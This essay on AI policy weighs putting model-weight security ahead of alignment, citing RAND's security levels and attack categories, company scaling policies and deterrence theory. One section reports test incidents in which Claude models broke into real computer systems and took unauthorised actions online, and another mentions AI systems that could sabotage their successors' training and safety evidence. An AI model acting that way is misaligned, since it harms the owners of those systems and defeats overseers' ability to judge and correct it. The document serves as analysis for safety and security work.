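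When allocating resources, a government or charitable funder should look for problems that companies have little reason to solve, and protection against foreign spies seems to be one of them. But the case for funding also depends on how much harm the spending would prevent, which neither Brundage nor RAND estimates. Brundage believes that companies have weaker incentives to provide good security than good safety, at least at the standard he wants, but says he cannot do the comparison justice in a short essay. Someone who thinks that companies neglect alignment just as badly could accept everything he says about theft and still give any additional money to alignment.

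### What theft does to a lead

The argument that ties security most closely to alignment concerns a developer's lead over its rivals. According to AI Lab Watch, if thieves can immediately take an AI system that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer "can't prioritize safety much without getting outraced". Such a system would be as useful to a company as making its employees ten times faster. AI Lab Watch guesses that this would make overall progress only about three times as fast, because computing power matters more than labour. But a rival with a stolen copy could accelerate too, and would not have to be careful.

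In Aschenbrenner's version, China steals an automated AI researcher at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. China could then automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. Each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive military advantage, so neither would dare to stop for safety checks. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a country could "cash in" a lead by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion, or by devoting much of its computing power to alignment. He thinks the United States could do this with a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months.

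A simple formula expresses the idea. Let L be the number of months that a developer's lead gives it for safety work, and let p be the probability that theft ends the lead. The expected time for safety work is

E = L(1 − p)

If, for illustration, the lead is four months and the chance of theft is 70 per cent, E is 4 × 0.3, or 1.2 months. If better security reduces the chance of theft to 30 per cent, E rises to 2.8 months, although the lead has not grown.

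An average of 1.2 months is slightly misleading, because in this model the developer has either four months or none. If a useful round of alignment work takes three months, the developer should care about its chance of having that long, which better security raises from 30 to 70 per cent. This way of looking at it is closer to Aschenbrenner's view, since he thinks a very short lead leaves no room to get safety right.

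The formula assumes that the theft happens before the developer has used any of its lead and removes the whole lead. If the theft instead happens at a random moment during the four months, the developer gets two months on average before it happens. The expected time is then L(1 − p/2), or 2.6 months. The result is the same if the theft happens immediately but removes only half the lead, for example because the thief has too few computers. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of a real lead would survive a theft, which is an empirical question.

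L must also be the lead over the nearest rival, which may not be Chinese. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company might be two months ahead of an American competitor and eight months ahead of a Chinese one. Keeping its weights from China would protect the two months it can spend on safety, but it could use the other six only if its American competitors slowed down as well.

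Security also uses up some of the lead. If it takes c months and reduces the chance of theft from 70 to 30 per cent, the expected time becomes (4 − c) × 0.7, which exceeds the original 1.2 months only if c is less than about 2.3. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent slowdown would use up 1.2 months over one year if a foreign rival did not slow down too. Over two years it would use up 2.4 months, leaving the developer slightly worse off than before. With the longer lead he hoped for, say 18 months, the same two-year slowdown would still double the expected time, from 5.4 months to 10.9. The argument is therefore weakest when leads are short, which is also when developers have the least time for safety. The remaining months may also be less productive, since *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to resist states will slow safety research a lot.

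Finally, the formula rests on the assumption that the developer will spend its lead on safety. If the developer uses the time to build a better product, the world would be no safer even if p were zero. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggest that developers would accept longer safety checks if they did not fear theft. If they are right, better security would both preserve the lead and make the developer more willing to spend it on safety. An undetected theft is the worst case, because the developer would take its four months believing it was still ahead while the thief used them to overtake it.

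Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could not count on winning by working faster if it lost its secrets. China may be able to build far more electricity capacity and larger data centres, and may be less cautious, so parity in models might be enough for it to win. He adds that even a narrow American victory would come after a race with no time for safety. But he doubts that companies can make the chance of theft small by themselves. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably get the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. At a 10 per cent chance of theft, the expected value of the invented four-month lead would be 3.6 months.

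Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and with no published result to correct him, the German project turned to heavy water. In Aschenbrenner's account, this wrong path doomed the German bomb. A single secret helped preserve a lead, but it mattered so much only because Bothe had made a mistake.

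The lead matters only if months of delay also make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says this has only recently become true. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) is less hopeful. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

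The argument from lead supports the claim that security is necessary for safety, if safety depends on someone using a lead well. If Lifland is right, security is still not sufficient, because even a perfectly protected lead would run out, and countries would then have to agree to slow down.

### What an inspector would need

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that others are keeping their promises. Some agreements would cover inference, the running of a trained model. They might, for example, forbid using a model to make weapons or require a safety filter to run alongside it. An inspector would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each had the agreed oversight. The inspector cannot know about every copy if a stolen one is running on hidden computers, even with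 free access to the official data centres.

Scher and Thiergart concluded that the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored places. This is harder than keeping foreign spies out, because the developer or its own government might sign an agreement and then secretly move a copy elsewhere. The security would have to stop even the model's owner from copying the weights, and foreign governments would have to be able to check that it did. They guessed that this would take one to five years to develop, and listed protecting weights among the things countries must start early.

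Scher and Thiergart also considered other ways to keep track of copies. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can use them, but the chips might not be secure enough. More speculatively, it could keep one small part of the model in a monitored data centre, so that no copy would work without that part. Governments could also control nearly all the world's AI chips, which Scher and Thiergart thought would take two to six years and be much more difficult. Such controls would probably be infeasible if the model could run on ordinary consumer hardware. Guarding the weights therefore looks like the best way to monitor inference, though perhaps not the only one.

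Many agreements could be verified without securing model weights. To enforce a limit on large training runs, inspectors would have to locate AI chips and check how they were being used, which they could still do if a model had been stolen. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought countries could set them up in less than a year. Amodei's own plan for slowing AI development relies on outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. They could see whether the company was keeping its commitments, but not what a thief was doing with a copy of its model. Verification depends on security much more for agreements about how countries use their models than for agreements about training.

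Aschenbrenner expects none of these agreements to last while the race is close. If a few months' lead could decide a war, he argues, every government would be tempted to cheat in secret and would suspect the others of cheating. He wants the democracies to build a clear lead and then offer China terms. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that an agreement may be unnecessary, at least for a while, if the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights. People who want to win the race and people who want to negotiate an end to it therefore both have reason to protect weights, so security makes sense for anyone who does not know which plan will prevail.

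Aschenbrenner might not want the same buildings as Scher and Thiergart. He asks for data centres as physically secure as the most secure military bases. Scher and Thiergart want AI data centres to be separate from sensitive military sites, so that foreign inspectors can enter without seeing other secrets.

### How strictly to take "first"

Brundage dislikes the idea of leaving safety until security is finished, and says that "in reality we should just be multi-tasking". He ranks problems by which most needs additional pressure now, and a company could act on his ranking without halting any research.

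Anthropic has since made security one of the conditions for training its next model. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. One reader of the post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might simply have been using its computers for the later stages of training other models, as it would have done anyway. Even if the delay is real, six weeks is long enough to repair known weaknesses but far less than the years that specialists expect SL5 to take.

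A strict condition at SL5 would mean stopping for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Harjas shares the fear of China but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks Chinese hackers could easily steal whatever American companies build.

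## The case against putting security first

Few critics of the security-first view want developers to leave their models unguarded. Some consider the behaviour of models and of their lawful owners at least as urgent as theft, while others would add protection only as models become more dangerous. A third group doubts that any company can keep a major state out, and a fourth thinks the secrecy that comes with strict protection has dangers of its own.

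### A guarded model can still do harm

In the summer of 2026, Claude models that no one had stolen broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three such incidents. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure their skill, and a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing, in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

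Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A correct network configuration would have prevented the first three incidents but would not have helped in the British test, because the testers wanted the model online and needed it to behave well there.

People who say that safety cannot wait are mainly concerned with dangers that remain even when a model is secure. Guarding the weights controls who has the model, but it does not change what the model does for its rightful owner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a danger that could arise entirely inside a company. AI systems that do much of a developer's work could interfere with the training of their successors, and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The owner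 may also make mistakes or intend harm. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls that would apply even to a company's chief executive.

Anthropic has already relaxed one security requirement partly for this reason. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders recruited by a state. The biological danger it had in mind would arise if large numbers of people had an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely than theft to cause this. The danger from automated AI research mostly did not involve stolen weights, since the fear was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company.

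The biological part of this reasoning holds only while the model gives each user modest help and the danger comes from the number of users. If one competent group could cause a catastrophe with a single copy, a theft would be as bad as a public jailbreak. Anthropic's policy now recommends much stronger security for models that could replace the world's few experts on novel biological weapons.

Advocates of security can reply that they never claimed security was enough on its own. Alignment protects the public only as long as whoever runs the model wants to keep it aligned, and a thief can train it away. The objection is stronger against any plan that postpones alignment until the weights are safe. A company following such a plan would spend years protecting a system that it might still be unable to trust.

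In practice the companies work on security and alignment together. In August 2026 OpenAI responded to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and to the growing hacking ability of its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists three areas of work: securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning, and alignment research. The first two would hinder both spies and misbehaving models. Where the work overlaps this much, the order matters little in practice. It matters more for work that mainly serves one goal, such as hardening buildings against spies or doing basic research on how models form their aims.

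### Raising protection as models improve

Other critics accept that dangerous models need strong protection but see no reason to impose it on models that are not yet dangerous. Strict security costs money and slows research, and a theft does little harm if the model offers the thief little that is new. These critics prefer what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, under which a developer must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model passes a given level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help make weapons.

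Such rules are now common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks of 12 companies. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The thresholds most often concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

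Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities it would need for each. Version 3.0, which METR examined, had separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. OpenAI's framework had two levels, High and Critical. A High model needed suitable security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model needed safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI intended to release it.

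OpenAI first applied the Critical level of its safety framework in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had begun revising the framework in August and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

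Anthropic's policy separates what the company thinks every frontier developer should do from what it plans to do itself. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| What AI systems can do | Security Anthropic recommends for all frontier developers | What Anthropic itself plans |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
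| Replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to make novel weapons | Roughly SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Sabotage work in places where people rely on them heavily | Internal compartments, code review and monitoring of the AI systems | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies and on its monitoring |
| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment assessments and tougher internal tests of safeguards |

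SL4 is RAND's standard for withstanding the routine operations of leading state hackers. Anthropic treats it as a rough guide, because the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard their weights against one another. The same model would therefore need less protection if the United States and China had an agreement both could enforce.

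The approach depends on noticing in time that a model has reached a threshold, and the threshold for automated research shows how difficult that is. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for ninefold progress. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold progress.

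Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed Anthropic's attempts to apply this test. In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unpublished version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean about 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought they probably had not. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined that the threshold had been met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the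 threshold.

Anthropic's standard implies that the industry now needs roughly SL4 security. A press report in early December put Anthropic at or just below level three.

This gap is the main reply to the threshold view. If a company starts building a protection only when it recognises that its model has crossed the threshold, the model will be under-protected for the recognition delay plus the building time. With a three-month delay and two years of building, that is 27 months. To avoid any gap, the company would have to begin building two years before the model crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. Its rule allows it to act on expectations, but that helps only if it can forecast years ahead.

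A defender of thresholds can answer that a company should start early on the parts that take long to build and impose the most burdensome restrictions later. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the savings that made thresholds attractive, because the company must pay for much of SL4 before it knows whether its models will need it.

### What companies promise when their rivals do less

The early frameworks made stricter promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required measures in place in time.

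Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. In its view, if one paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The measures in the middle column of the table above are therefore recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

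Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can. If only one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

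These commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protection. In that case, Anthropic doesn't have to delay, but it must publicly explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and describe the benefits of continuing. If its argument relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. American frontier companies are usually only a few months apart, so the promise to delay while in the lead would seldom apply for long.

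OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

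The reasoning behind such clauses is good, and it applies to theft as well as misuse. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and a spy agency needs only one of them. If each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of losing its weights, the agency has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one model. If one company spends heavily and reduces its own chance to 5 per cent, the agency's chance falls only to 53 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to 14 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from companies acting together, so a company can reasonably hesitate to spend the money alone.

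But every company can reason this way, and then none of them acts. A clause that excuses a developer because of its rivals gives it little reason to act first, and outsiders will find it hard to check claims about how well a rival protects its models. These clauses are minimum promises, however, and a company can exceed them. Anthropic, for example, chose its current delay in training its next model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders have no comparable power to require an extension.

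### If states will get in anyway

In one forum discussion, a participant proposed calling security "state-proof" if a Chinese operation that ranked among the country's three most important cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. The participant thought this roughly matched RAND's SL5.

Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that such security does not exist. The critic argued that RAND's list of attacks left out many standard espionage techniques, and that no company would adopt even the measures on the list, especially network isolation and supplier control. The critic had often told clients that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted, but the clients refused it, installed something much weaker, and called it equivalent. The critic added that even perfect enforcement of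 access rules would be useless if the rules contained a mistake. After the two clarified how large an attack they meant, the critic still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in daily use for two years.

Even the standard that the critic thought unattainable is fairly modest. If the risk is constant over time, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years implies a 23 to 43 per cent chance of theft within five. Someone who wants to keep a model from China for many years would therefore also need other measures.

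A commenter had already drawn that conclusion in 2022. The commenter thought that AI companies could make themselves hard targets for most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from getting at least the source code, because they can recruit insiders and tamper with supplies. In the commenter's view, those states would have to cooperate for other reasons, such as treaties or a threat of mutual destruction.

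Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed this idea into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state that races for a monopoly on superintelligence to alarm its rivals, because it would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

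They set out a ladder of possible attacks that begins with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights and spoiling a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They think attackers have the advantage at every stage. Nobody can now defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

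Deterrence of this kind needs rivals to see each other's projects. A government that can't tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service might attack the wrong data centre or miss the right one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections as well as spying. They compare the inspections with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a facility and report whether it was complying, without revealing code or secrets. They favour understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

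The same strategy nevertheless calls for strong protection of weights against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Such actors are less predictable and so harder to deter, which is why the great powers must deny them the technology, as they do with fissile material. This seems to leave room for security that stops criminals and terrorists but still lets the great powers watch each other. That security may be harder to achieve than it sounds, since a small hostile state can have a capable intelligence agency, and stopping one would take something like SL4.

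The strategy conflicts with SL5 less than it first appears to, because inspectors can count chips and check what a data centre is training without taking a copy of the model. The conflict is greater if a developer hides everything, because its rivals might assume the worst.

A more serious problem is that rivals might not detect a dangerous project in time. Anthropic has failed to notice acceleration in its own research even though it had all the data. A foreign agency would have only fragments of that data, and might notice a danger late or see one that did not exist. Deterrence also works less well against theft than against open competition. An agency that steals a finished model avoids the large, visible training run that would have provoked sabotage, and destroying the victim's data centre would not destroy the stolen copy.

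Security also does not have to be perfect to be useful. If it delays a theft by a year, governments have another year to negotiate. Agreements about how countries use their models require the weights to be protected in any case.

Lifland thinks the American lead is too short to allow time to make AI safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. That fallback depends on having a lead, and therefore on protecting the weights. So people who prefer a treaty still need security unless they are sure of getting one.

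The critic in the forum discussion also suggested, in passing, not building the model that attackers would target. Advocates of a strict security condition say much the same. The belief that states will always manage to break in can therefore support either putting less emphasis on security or halting frontier development. Anyone who chooses to put less emphasis on security has to believe that the world can live with rival states having the model.

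### When protection itself does harm

The remaining critics think strong security could make AI more dangerous. One of them described two extremes on a forum. If anyone could steal any model, few people would invest in training one, because nobody could profit or gain a military advantage by doing so. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have an enormous incentive to race. The writer suspected that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

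A little arithmetic shows when this is likely. Let V be the value of a model to a developer who alone has it, q the chance of theft, and s the share of the value that the developer keeps after a theft. The developer's expected gain is

G = V(1 − q + qs)

Suppose the model is worth $100 billion and a theft destroys three-quarters of that, so that s is 0.25. If better security reduces the chance of theft from 70 to 30 per cent, the expected gain rises from $47.5 billion to $77.5 billion, and the developer can justify spending much more on the race. If a theft destroys only a tenth of the value, the expected gain rises from $93 billion to $97 billion, and the spending the developer can justify hardly changes.

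The writer had noticed that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI even though major states could almost certainly have stolen its models, which does not fit the theory. One possible explanation is that a foreign intelligence agency that steals a model does not necessarily take its owner's customers, so in the formula s may be close to one for investors. It is probably much lower for a government that wants a military advantage. Better security would then have little effect on the commercial race but could intensify the race between states. The writer also set misuse aside, and granted that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security.

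Espionage can sometimes reduce the pressure to race. The 2022 commenter who doubted that companies could keep states out also pointed out that a developer may cut fewer corners if its government knows that its rivals are far behind. Spies can also help check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm. Spying for these purposes requires finding out how far a rival has got, which an agency can do without copying the rival's weights.

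Concentration of power is a larger worry. Aschenbrenner suspects that only a government project can keep China out. If he is right, the search for the strongest protection tends to lead to a single, secretive organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a monopoly. They describe a proposal from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They imagine it as a desert compound, visible to satellites and open to attack, and do not believe that China would wait for an American victory. They also warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence could use it for surveillance thorough enough to make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow.

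Secrecy can concentrate power inside a company too. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read its complete risk reports. It now guarantees the complete version to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions, because the company has grown and some of the information is highly sensitive. This is a sensible precaution against spies, but it means fewer people can notice if management understates a danger.

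Security can also constrain the people in charge. A rule that several people must approve any change to a model prevents a chief executive from secretly retraining it for private ends, and complete logs make an attempt easier to discover. An open-weight model has no such controls, although everyone has access to it. Whether security concentrates power depends largely on who can change the rules and whether those people must also follow them.

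The harm to outside scrutiny is easier to see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to unpublished data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning. Zinner adds that the missing material includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic relied partly on expectations about future models when it declared the threshold met.

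Trusted reviewers are a partial solution. When a risk report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, Anthropic must show every part of the full text to at least one outside reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish their disagreements, including objections to the redactions. METR disagreed openly with Anthropic about the threshold, so this kind of scrutiny can work. But the public still has to rely on a few reviewers, and each one is another person a spy could approach.

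Finally, secrecy can keep safety methods from the companies that need them. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety techniques it publishes. He says responsible practices also spread when job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. Strict limits on what researchers may publish or discuss would weaken both effects. Voluntary security would also burden careful developers most, since careless ones would not adopt it.

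Much of this damage comes from hiding knowledge, which a developer can avoid while still guarding its weights. It can publish a method for detecting deception, or disclose how fast its research is accelerating, without letting anyone copy the model. But a detailed account of why its research has accelerated may show rivals how to do the same. And even a developer that guards only its weights keeps exclusive use of the model, which makes races and monopolies attractive.

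### The facts in dispute

People on both sides could agree about values and still disagree about security, because they expect different things to happen.

Supporters and critics of putting security first disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out for long enough to matter. If it cannot, even at great expense, the choice is between treaties, deterrence and not building the model. Whether people think a delay of a few years would be enough depends on whether they expect governments to make use of it.

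People also disagree about how much a theft would matter. Guarding the weights preserves much of a developer's lead if a thief would otherwise need years to catch up, but little of it if rivals can train an equivalent model within months or get most of its abilities by distillation.

People also disagree about where the most harm will come from. Anthropic relaxed its requirements on insiders because it expected more harm from jailbreaks and from its own models than from stolen weights. Someone who expects foreign agencies or terrorist groups to do the most damage would have decided differently, and so would someone who thinks attackers can already get in easily through AI companies' trusted staff and suppliers.

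The case for thresholds depends on whether warning comes early enough to build the slowest protection in time, and on whether AI itself can speed up that work. It also depends on whether companies will pay for protection that their competitors lack, or will wait for governments to require it of everyone.

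## Can model weights be kept from a determined state?

A state that wants a company's model weights can choose among many ways to steal them, and the company has to defend against all of them. In 2024, RAND listed 38 different kinds of attack, most of which have been used against real organisations. It included a few others because several experts vouched for unpublicised cases, or because most of those who commented expected the attack to happen.

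### Thirty-eight ways in

The table groups the attacks into nine categories and gives the experts' ratings from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each rating covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). Where ratings within a category differ, the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Kind of attack | Number | Examples | Amateurs (OC1) | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Top state operations (OC5) |
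|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws in software, known or unknown | 1–3 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Misusing genuine credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords | 2–3 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Flaws or backdoors in encryption | 1 | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
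| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers | 1–2 | 1–4 | 3–5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading a computer's stray radio signals | 1 | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, break-ins, military takeover | 1–2 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Compromised equipment or code | 1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
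| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate | 1 | 1–4 | 5 |

Experts rated how likely different attackers were to succeed at 38 attacks, where success means only getting closer to the weights of a company with basic protection. Amateurs got the lowest rating for 28 of the attacks, while a top-priority state operation got the highest rating for 20. The experts gave the state operation no more than a 40 per cent chance for only two attacks: planting a deliberate backdoor in an access control system and seizing the site by military force.

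States have a particular advantage in zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. RAND cites an estimate that a zero-day typically stays hidden for five years after an attacker finds it. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop someone with two zero-days, but someone with 50 can break the monitoring too. Chinese law requires people who discover such flaws to tell the state before the maker.

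Ordinary carelessness also helps attackers. Intruders breached LastPass, a password manager, partly by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Others got into the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

The ratings describe 2024, and some of the low ones are probably out of date. The experts thought amateurs had little chance of finding a zero-day. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force mentioned in her talk *Security* that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's later Astra model can both find and exploit such flaws.

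### What each security level adds

At SL3, even researchers who are allowed to use the weights can't read them directly. RAND describes three ways to let people work on a model without giving them a file to copy. Researchers can use a few approved functions, such as one that takes text and returns text. The security team has to check these carefully, since someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returned any single weight on request. Researchers who want to run other code can do so on a server that limits output to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 GB could leave in a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. Researchers who need complete freedom can work in a closed room on computers with no outside connection, but they can't carry storage devices in or out.

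At most 100 people would have permission to use the restricted server, 50 to use the closed room, and 20 to copy the weights. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and an elite outside team would try to break in, sometimes starting with an employee's credentials.

SL4 relies much more on hardware, because a state may know of many flaws in any software. The company keeps the weights in a separate machine, room or data centre, whose outgoing connections can carry no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. Staff remove cameras and Wi-Fi parts and fill USB ports with glue. Requests pass through simple chips that cannot run other programs, and activity logs leave by a one-way link so that an intruder cannot edit them. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to object. The security team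 has about 100 members and can overrule product managers.

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside a sealed device that cannot release them. Nobody enters the facility unsupervised. If the system breaks down, the company accepts the outage rather than connect an outside device to find the fault. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, because small timing differences can reveal information about it. Engineers also prove mathematically that key hardware behaves as designed.

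RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence at each higher security level, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of defeating any one layer, and the chances are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 9 per cent of the time, four 0.8 per cent of the time, and eight less than once in 10,000 attempts.

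Real layers are rarely that independent. If a single weakness, such as a corrupt administrator or a flaw in a shared chip, has a 5 per cent chance of defeating them all, the attacker's chance of success never falls below 5 per cent, however many layers the company adds.

Companies have moved up this scale slowly. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and starting to reach SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had a few SL4 measures. The press reports of December 2026 still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

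### A design for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a building plan than RAND's list of measures. The SL5 Task Force published this draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 after months of work with security staff from the leading AI companies. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare and presents them as additions to a catalogue of security controls that the standards agency NIST publishes.

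The design mainly suits a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could then give up those sales and keep the model off the internet.

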